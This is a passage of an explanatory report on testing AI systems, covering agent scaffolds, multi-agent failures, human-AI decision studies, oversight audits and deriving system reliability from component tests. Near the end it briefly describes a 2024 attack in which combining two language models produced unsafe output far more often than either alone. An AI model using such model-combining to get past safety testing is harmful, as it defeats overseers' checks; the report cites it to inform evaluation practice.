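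The scaffold had a larger effect on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The leaderboard team had used its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes what happened when the team switched to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists the scores.

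| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 had the highest score in CORE-Agent and the lowest in Claude Code. The team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The team later corrected grading errors, which raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%, but that gain was unrelated to the scaffold.

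*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because agents do not solve exactly the same tasks on every run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most comparisons use a single run of each combination. They cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged set-up differed by up to 6 percentage points. By that standard, the 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 is too large to dismiss, but chance could explain much of the 9-point drop for Opus 4.1.

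Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding scaffolds and also repeated runs without changing anything. On 45 hard software tasks, a median of 13% of tasks changed outcome, both when they switched scaffolds and when they reran the same one. No scaffold was best for every model. However, with only 45 tasks, their comparison would detect a difference of about 12 points only half the time. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of 12 comparisons.

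There were also exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in one scaffold, OpenCode, than in the other two. The gap was associated with answers that reached an output length limit, because OpenCode does not let a model continue an answer that has been cut off. The limit would not hurt a model that writes shorter answers. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of the other scaffolds.

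How much a scaffold helps also depends on what it replaces. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared those two scaffolds with the ones METR normally uses. It measured the length of tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take humans. Claude Code did not improve the result for Opus 4.5, the model that had gained 36 points on CORE-Bench, and Codex did not improve it for GPT-5.

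Averages can hide such differences between models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated one average effect for each model and each scaffold across many benchmarks. The range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of scaffold effects, which is good evidence that the choice of model usually matters more. But a scaffold that helps one model and harms another can have an average effect near zero. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks and looked for effects specific to particular pairings of model and scaffold. Kimi-K3 scored about 7 points lower in Claude Code than the averages for that model and that scaffold would predict.

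### Several agents together

A system with several agents has more connections where something can go wrong. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that interaction can make an agent's existing failures more or less common, and can create failures that no single agent has.

Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent frameworks working on coding, mathematics and general tasks. The frameworks failed 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Experts studied 150 logs and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of results. A language model then labelled the full collection. The most frequent design failure was repeating steps, at 15.7%. Many of the runs used older models such as GPT-4o, so the failure rates are out of date, but newer agents can still misunderstand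 each other.

The researchers did not test each agent alone, so they could not tell how many failures were integration faults. One of their changes suggests that some failures came from the rules for working together. In ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company, the chief product officer could end a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say helped raise task success by 9.4%.

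*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without checking them. In centralised teams, one agent assigned the work and checked it. In decentralised teams, agents discussed their results with each other, and hybrid teams combined central control with discussion. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team type and benchmark, giving teams and single agents the same tools and matched computing budgets.

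Whether a team of agents outperformed a single agent depended on the task. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time on average and a centralised team 63.1%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, a centralised team 28.2% and an independent team 17.0%. The planning tasks required a short series of steps, such as looking up a recipe, moving the materials and making the item. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although a single agent could see both immediately. Each agent could complete its own part correctly while the messages between them used up the computing budget.

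Teams also passed errors along. Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by poor coordination. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The study used just 20 tasks per combination on two of its six benchmarks, so small differences on those benchmarks mean little.

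Errors can pass from agent to agent without any obvious sign. In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the system gave a confident estimate anyway. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tested a range of multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without an error message. A test that checks only whether each agent completed its step would miss these failures.

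### When a later component catches errors

A system can also perform better than its components would alone. The benefits office's caseworker cleared most of the correct claims that the software had picked, and software can do similar checking. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four language models on 156 cases involving banks' rules of conduct, using five scaffolds. The scaffold with a reviewer had the highest average score, 92.1%, and the one that made the model search for the relevant policy had the lowest, 87.3%. One model scored 93.6% with the reviewer scaffold and 82.1% with the search scaffold, but another showed no detectable difference between scaffolds.

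Kapoor and colleagues similarly found in their logs that agents were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, when they checked their work, for example by writing tests for their code. Agents that corrected a mistake during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. These are correlations, and some tasks may be easier both to check and to solve.

A team of AI agents can outperform a single agent even without checks. In the financial tasks studied by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams improved on single agents by 80.8% in relative terms, and independent teams, which had no checks, improved by 57%. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from dividing up the research, and the rest from checking and coordination.

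A check can also remove correct answers. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents criticised each other's estimates, and the group abandoned a correct minority view. A test of a reviewer therefore needs to count both the correct answers the reviewer rejects and the mistakes it catches.

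## Should the people who use the system be part of the test?

The people who use an AI system choose what information to give it and what to do with its answer, so like any other component, they can add or remove errors. In the invented example of the benefits office, the caseworker did both, clearing most of the correct claims but also some misstated ones. Studies with real users have also found large effects.

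### Medical advice for the public

In a study released in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help members of the public make health decisions. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), 1,298 people in the UK took part, across ten scenarios about conditions such as anaemia and gallstones. Participants had to identify the condition and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or contacting their general practitioner.

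The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used their normal resources, such as a search engine. They also ran the three models on the scenarios without participants.

| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose a correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

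People who used a language model did no better than the control group on either measure. A hospital that had seen only the 94.9% result would have expected the tool to be very useful.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect details, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* adds that replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, which made it hard for people to work out what to do. The 30 conversations show that these problems occur, but they are too few to show how much each contributed.

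Participants worked from written scenarios, and people may describe their own symptoms better or worse than those in a scenario. All three models are also old now. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners used several newer models on biology tasks and beat a control group on seven of eight benchmarks. Newer models can therefore help beginners a good deal, but these beginners still often scored lower than the models did alone.

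### When people and AI do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to see how common this pattern is. They measured each effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples.

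People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). The second comparison is demanding, partly because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by chance. It is also irrelevant where the law requires a person to decide. For example, a benefits office that is not allowed to refuse claims automatically needs to know whether the software improves its caseworkers' decisions.

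The results varied widely with the task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.27). When they created something, such as text or an image, it did better (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance.

It mattered more who was stronger to begin with. Combinations gained when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and lost when the AI was better (g = -0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used an AI with 73% accuracy on two different tasks:

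| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI. If they are right, an office that buys a risk model because its caseworkers are poor at spotting misstatements should expect those caseworkers to be poor at spotting the model's mistakes too.

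Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = -0.35). Few studies appear in both analyses, so this is good support for the original finding, although the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Results were better in experiments that gave people and AI separate subtasks. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone, so most of them cannot show whether the AI would have done better without people.

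Even experts can do worse with an AI system than the system does alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

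### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a complete screening process, including the radiologists, and it did well. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas.

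*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. The latest publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), covers interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

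| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

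AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than standard screening, with 44% fewer readings. The main question was whether it would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with standard screening. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore passed, but the trial does not show that it reduces interval cancers.

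The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, is here the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. In the AI group it was 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. That group had 420 cancers in total and the other had 355, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

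In an earlier analysis of the trial, the software placed 490 mammograms in its highest-risk group, according to The Hospitalist. Radiologists called back only 189 of these women, and 136 of them had cancer. Calling back all 490 would have meant further tests for another 301 women.

AI helped here but not in the study by Bean and colleagues, possibly because its output was easier to check. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a marked area quickly, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. MASAI also divided the work between software and people, which was associated with better results in *AutoAnalysis*. But MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, and it introduced the risk scores and the markings together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

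The trial also covered one product in one country. Results from routine screening elsewhere are consistent with its findings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

### What each kind of test can show

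| Test | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Whether the model can do the task when it has the right information | Whether users will supply that information and act on the answer |
| Person alone | The level of performance that the system has to beat | Whether AI would raise or lower it |
| Both together | Whether AI improves people's decisions | Whether better decisions lead to better outcomes |
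| Routine use | What happens to patients or claimants | Which component was responsible |

Better decisions do not always lead to measurably better outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. Adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics moved the estimate in the tool's favour, but the result could still be due to chance. There may be a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect.

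The benefits office could run the first three tests on the same 1,000 claims. If the caseworkers and the software each did well alone but did badly together, the office would know to look at how the screen presents the scores.

### The case for leaving people out

The most practical objection is that a test with caseworkers takes up their working time. Langer, Lazar and Baum add in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that such tests require expertise in experiments with people, that the results may not carry over to other settings, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them. Measuring outcomes is even more demanding. For the Kenyan tool, detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

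Bean and colleagues concluded that simulated conversations do not predict the problems real users have, although replacing users with simulated ones would be cheaper. A more promising way to reduce the cost is to measure people's decisions and leave long-term outcomes to larger studies. A few dozen participants can be enough to detect a large effect on decisions.

Users also differ, so the result depends on who takes part. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A vendor could fairly object that its score would depend on whom the customer hires, but the customer needs to know how much experience affects the results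 before giving the software to new staff. The tester can report results by experience level, and the vendor can still publish a score for the software alone.

The last objection is that if the combination fails, the vendor can blame the users and the employer can blame the vendor. The law may not settle who is responsible. Sánchez points out that a doctor might be liable either for following wrong advice or for rejecting correct advice. Leaving people out of the test would not make responsibility any clearer, but testing both the parts and the combination at least helps to locate the fault. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models scored highly when tested without users, which shows that they could identify the conditions and that the problem lay in the exchange with users.

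The office can reasonably leave users out of a test that compares two document readers before a purchase, but it should include them in any test it uses to predict how many honest claimants it will refuse.

### Testing human supervision

GAO has auditors collect supervision procedures and workload assessments, but an office can have both while its caseworkers still approve whatever the software picks. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more specific. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable supervisors to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The EU has postponed these duties, which will apply to many high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

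Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check such requirements. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether staff have had training, or observe whether supervisors detect and correct bad outputs. The checklist is much cheaper, but Uber's test vehicle in Tempe would have met an item on whether the operator could take control, even though the operator was looking down.

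Training is also weak evidence that users will catch a system's errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice from a language model in which the researchers had planted serious errors reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice.

Planting errors is probably the most useful test an auditor can run, if the auditor also counts how often people reject good advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how physicians responded to both right and wrong advice. In the study, 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they were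 wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

That second figure combines two very different results. Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they saw no such support. An auditor should therefore include convincing wrong outputs as well as obviously wrong ones. The samples are small, and the confidence interval for the 64.6% runs from 51% to 78%, so an auditor who needs a precise figure will have to plant far more errors than this.

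The rate of harm from wrong AI predictions also depends on which readings are counted. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists worsened their diagnosis by adopting a wrong AI prediction in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the rate among them was 10%. The 0.2% rate indicates how much harm to expect while the AI stays accurate, but the 10% rate is more useful for judging how well the pathologists would protect patients if its accuracy fell.

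Many offices already log how often staff override the software, but the log is hard to interpret. Sánchez notes that a rate near zero could mean that staff accept everything or that the software is nearly always right. Agweyu and colleagues addressed this by having experts review 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. The experts rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians ignored the advice in 23% of cases and followed it only partly in 57%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28% of cases. The main weakness was that clinicians relied on the AI too little, which a test using only planted errors would have missed.

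At the benefits office, the caseworker cleared 82% of the correct claims that the software had picked and refused 86% of the misstated ones, but never saw the other 30 misstated claims because the software hadn't picked them. An auditor could mix copies of past unpicked claims into the caseworker's pile to test whether the caseworker would have caught the misstated ones. To measure how much the risk score sways caseworkers, the auditor could show it to only half of them. The auditor could also compare decisions between groups of claimants, because caseworkers can widen or narrow racial disparities.

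The test should also include people working under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their estimates appeared to be less accurate under time pressure.

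## Can system performance be worked out from component tests?

Component tests are usually cheaper than system tests, so an office would save money if it could calculate the system's performance from them. Suppose the benefits office's document reader gets every income right on 95% of claims, and the risk model and threshold sort 90% of claims correctly when the incomes are right. The software's overall success rate depends on whether the two kinds of error fall on the same claims.

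### Combining success rates

Multiplying the two rates gives 95% × 90% = 85.5%. This assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a misread claim is as likely as any other to be one the model would missort. Without that assumption, the tests give only a range. Out of 100 claims, suppose the reader misreads 5 and the model would missort 10. The system gets 85 right if these are 15 different claims, and 90 right if the 5 are among the 10.

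The same reasoning applies to any number of components that must all succeed. The system's error rate is at least as high as the worst component's, and at most the sum of all the components' error rates. For *n* components with success rates p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ system success rate ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The range of possible system success rates widens quickly as components are added. Ten components that each succeed 99% of the time give a system that succeeds between 90% and 99% of the time. With twenty steps at 95% each, the system's success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, and would be 36% if the errors were independent.

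Where one component backs up another, the system fails only if both fail. Two checks that each miss 5% of errors will together miss 0.25% if their misses are independent, but up to 5% if both miss the same errors.

These ranges depend on two further assumptions. One is that the system succeeds only when every component does. In the benefits office, a misread income may still leave a claim on the correct side of the threshold, and two errors occasionally cancel out. The minimum of 85% still holds then, but the system's success rate could exceed 90%.

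The other assumption is that the component rates hold for the inputs the system receives in use. If the office measured the reader's 95% on clean scans but claimants send in phone photographs, its rate might be only 80%. The range would then be 70% to 80%, and the original test results would not show this.

Multiplying the two components' rates gives the exact rate for the whole system, even if the components aren't independent, as long as the second rate is measured on the cases that the first component passes on. In the earlier test with real scans, the software picked 70% of the misstated claims, and the caseworker refused 60 of every 70 it picked, or 86%. The product is 60%, the recall of the whole process. But the 86% depends on which claims the software picks as well as on the caseworker, so new software that picked subtler misstatements could lower it.

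### From a confusion matrix to a car's behaviour

System performance is harder to calculate when one component acts on another's output many times in a row. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) presents a method for this. In its example, a car approaches a spot on the sidewalk that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop just before the spot if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise. A perception model labels what is on the sidewalk, and a controller adjusts the car's speed according to the label.

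The calculation starts from the perception model's confusion matrix. The researchers made up this one for illustration:

| Label | Pedestrian present | Other object present | Nothing present |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| "Other object" | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| "Nothing" | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The method then has four steps:

1. Divide the road into cells, and describe the car by its cell and its speed. The example has 65 cells, with the sidewalk spot beside cell 57. The car's speed can change by at most 1 at each step.
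2. For every combination of cell and speed, work out what the controller does after each label. After "nothing" it speeds up, after "other object" it slows to a speed of 1, and after "pedestrian" it slows so as to stop in cell 56.
3. Look up the probability of each label in the matrix, and add together those that lead to the same next cell and speed. With a pedestrian present, a car at its top speed of 10 slows to 9 after "pedestrian" or "other object" (12/15) and stays at 10 after "nothing" (3/15). The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.
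4. Use a model-checking program to calculate the probability that the car meets the requirement from a given starting point.

A car with a top speed of 1 can stop in a single step, so only the last label matters. If the object is not a pedestrian, the car wrongly stops only if that label is "pedestrian", so it behaves correctly with probability 13/15, or 87%. Likewise, it stops for a pedestrian with probability 10/15, or 67%.

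A car that starts at a speed of 10 has just enough road to stop if it slows down at every step. For that to happen, the perception model must output "pedestrian" or "other object" nine times in a row and then "pedestrian". The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper misplaces the decimal point and gives 0.895.) The perception model's recall is 67% for both cars.

Higher recall usually comes with lower precision, which makes the car stop more often when nobody is there. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either measure can't meet all the car's requirements, and that the best balance between them depends on the controller and the requirements.

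### What average error rates leave out

The calculation draws each label from the matrix independently of the previous one. The system labels a pedestrian "nothing" 20% of the time, so the probability of two such errors in a row is 4%. But if a dark coat causes the first error, a second is far more likely, and the probability of both could approach 20%. Real systems can also keep track of an object they detected a moment earlier, so a single missed frame may do no harm. The method could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic for a real car. The calculation also assumes that the pedestrian stands still.

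A single matrix also gives every error the same weight, although missing a nearby pedestrian is more dangerous than missing one far away. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, therefore built a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance. They also changed the matrix to count whether the detector recognised that any pedestrian was present, because a car needs to stop for a group of pedestrians whether the detector finds one of them or all five.

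One test ran an existing camera-based detector on scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Within 10 metres, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians. In the simulation, a car with a top speed of 1 met its requirements about 20% of the time. Separating the results by distance roughly doubled the calculated success rate at low speeds for the same detector. The success rate came close to 100% only for simulated detectors that found more than 99% of pedestrians.

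Counting in this way can also overstate a detector's performance. In a later thesis chapter, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, Badithela notes that a detector could get credit for finding a pedestrian behind the car while missing one in front. The chapter therefore divides each distance band into patches about as wide as a car and scores each patch separately. Even with a better, lidar-based detector, which found 63% of pedestrians overall, the calculated success rates fell well short of what safety-critical uses often require, between one failure in a million and one in a billion.

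Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the confusion-matrix method to an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways. They added confidence intervals because a matrix built from a limited set of images is uncertain. A component's accuracy can also vary with conditions such as lighting. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet, a taxiing model from Boeing, estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. An average over equal numbers of each would be about 73%, which would misstate the model's accuracy in both conditions.

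Watson and colleagues build one matrix for each condition and then join the conditions in sequence. If an aircraft taxis in bright light and then in the dark, its chance of leaving the safe area is the chance of leaving it in the bright stretch, plus the chance of getting through that stretch and then leaving it in the dark. The calculation also tracks the aircraft's position when the light changes, because an aircraft that enters the dark stretch off-centre has less room for error. They can also put an upper limit on the failure rate when the order of conditions is unknown. But someone has to list the conditions beforehand and collect images for each, so the result does not cover fog, for example, unless fog was on the list.

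### Contracts and fault trees

Engineers can also work in the opposite direction, deriving a requirement for each component from a requirement for the system. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component will do if its surroundings meet certain conditions. The contract for the benefits office's document reader might guarantee monthly incomes in euros, correct on 95% of claims, if scans have a certain resolution. If the risk model's contract assumed annual incomes, engineers could find the mismatch by comparing the two contracts, before running any tests.

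Badithela's thesis chapter works through a numerical example, again with the car and the pedestrian:

- The system contract requires the car to behave correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1*d*), where *d* is the distance to the crosswalk, from 1 to 10 units. The requirement is strictest close to the crosswalk.
- The controller's contract assumes that the detector finds at least 60% of pedestrians. If it finds a share *t* of them, the controller guarantees correct behaviour with a probability of at least 1.58*t* − 0.622.
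- Setting the controller's guarantee equal to the system requirement and solving for *t* gives the detector's contract: it must find a share of at least 1.02 − 0.063*d*, and never less than 60%.

The detector must therefore find 95.7% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and 70.5% at a distance of 5. Its developers can test this without a car. If the detector passes and the controller meets its own contract, the system meets its requirement.

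A contract makes a component test much more informative, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the contracts. The controller's formula came from calculations on a sample of possible error rates, so it could in principle fail for a combination that wasn't sampled. Watson and colleagues point out that contracts also provide no measure of how safe the system is when a component fails to meet them. And someone has to notice an assumption before a contract can cover it. In the Tempe crash, Uber's path prediction relied on a stable classification that no other component guaranteed.

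A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and traces it back to the component failures that could cause it. The branches meet at "or" gates, where any one failure is enough, and "and" gates, where every failure must occur. To estimate the probability of the unwanted event, an analyst multiplies probabilities at an "and" gate if the events are independent, and adds them at an "or" gate, which is approximately right if the events are rare.

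At the benefits office, the unwanted event might be the refusal of a correct claim, which requires the software to pick the claim *and* the caseworker to fail to clear it. The software picks 12.2% of correct claims. Suppose a separate test, on a random mix of correct claims, found that the caseworker wrongly refuses 5%. The tree would give 12.2% × 5%, or about 0.6%, which is 5 or 6 of the 900 correct claims. The office actually refused 20. The claims the software picks are also harder for a person, perhaps because the same misread income misleads both.

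*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) makes this objection in general terms. Fault tree calculations assume that the basic failures are independent, which may be untrue when they share a cause. The paper proposes causal Bayesian networks, diagrams in which one cause can lead to several failures. For example, arrows could run from fog to both camera failure and lidar failure. The analyst then needs to know how often there is fog and how often each sensor fails in it, which takes more data than estimating each sensor's average failure rate.

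Machine learning also changes what counts as a basic failure. A traditional fault tree might include a broken wire, but a perception model can give a wrong answer when nothing is broken. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) includes the model's insufficient performance as a basic event in the fault tree for a camera-based alert, and assigns it a share of the system's total allowed failure probability. To keep the example simple, it assumes that the camera works properly, that no other object resembles the sign the model is meant to detect, and that no data are lost between components. These assumptions exclude many of the integration faults that a system test is meant to find.

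Analysts also have to decide what total risk to allow. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) builds a tree for the event of an autonomous underwater vehicle getting too close to equipment it should avoid, and describes adjusting the component probabilities over several rounds until the total risk is tolerable. It suggests human performance as a benchmark, but notes there may be too few records of how often human divers and operators have accidents.

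### Passing evidence up from one level to the next

Most engineers test a system in stages rather than calculate its performance from component results. They test the components first, then larger groups of components, and finally the whole system. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), US military developmental testing, which checks a design as engineers work on it, covers components, subsystems, and the integration of hardware and software.

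Staged testing saves work because testers at each level can use evidence from the level below. If the document reader has passed a test on 10,000 payslips, they can concentrate next on how it sends incomes to the risk model. They still test the combination because they expect some surprises, but they rely on the lower-level results to decide what to leave out.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, set out two conditions for working out a system's performance from component tests. First, a component's behaviour in its own test must be a reliable guide to its behaviour in the system, so that testers can trace any difference to how engineers joined the parts. Second, testers must be able to work out the system's behaviour from the components and their specified interactions. They argue that systems of AI agents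 meet neither condition.

Their reason is that the connection between two ordinary programs is a fixed specification, whereas agents write their messages to each other during the task. Suppose the benefits office used one agent to investigate claims and another to draft decisions. The drafting agent might do well when testers gave it notes written by staff. In use, it would receive notes from the investigating agent, which could be longer, vaguer or wrongly confident, so the tests would not have covered the conditions it works in.

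Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. They think all eight hold less well for agents.

| Assumption behind the tests | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | An agent can take many different sequences of steps, and longer tasks allow far more of them |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses what to search for and read |
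| The connected tools and services stay the same | Operators or agents can add tools and further agents after testing |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | A small early difference affects every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | The agent's stored memory changes its behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent sets and reorders its own subgoals |
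| Components behave in the system as they did alone | Agents receive one another's output instead of test inputs |
| A person can supervise the system | Agents act quickly and delegate work, which leaves less time to intervene |

They describe four ways in which evidence from component tests can fail for a group of agents. First, the group may behave in a way that testers cannot trace to any one agent. They cite 2024 guidance from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office for this problem. Second, outputs that are individually sound may contradict each other, as when a supply plan and an attack plan assume different timetables. Third, an error may gain credibility as one agent after another repeats it. Fourth, the way the agents are connected may affect results as much as the agents themselves.

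Richard and colleagues inferred most of this from the properties of agents and of existing tests, and did no experiments. They also relied on public documents, so military testers may already have unpublished solutions. They do cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker who combined two language models got unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model alone produced it less than 3% of the time. The experiment tested a deliberate attack rather than a team of cooperating agents, but it shows that two models that pass safety tests separately can be unsafe together.

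The argument against inferring system performance from component tests is stronger for good results than for bad ones. An agent that misreads payslips in its own test will probably misread them in a team too, though another agent might catch the mistakes. Component tests can therefore rule out poor agents with little effort, even if they can't show that a team of good ones will work.

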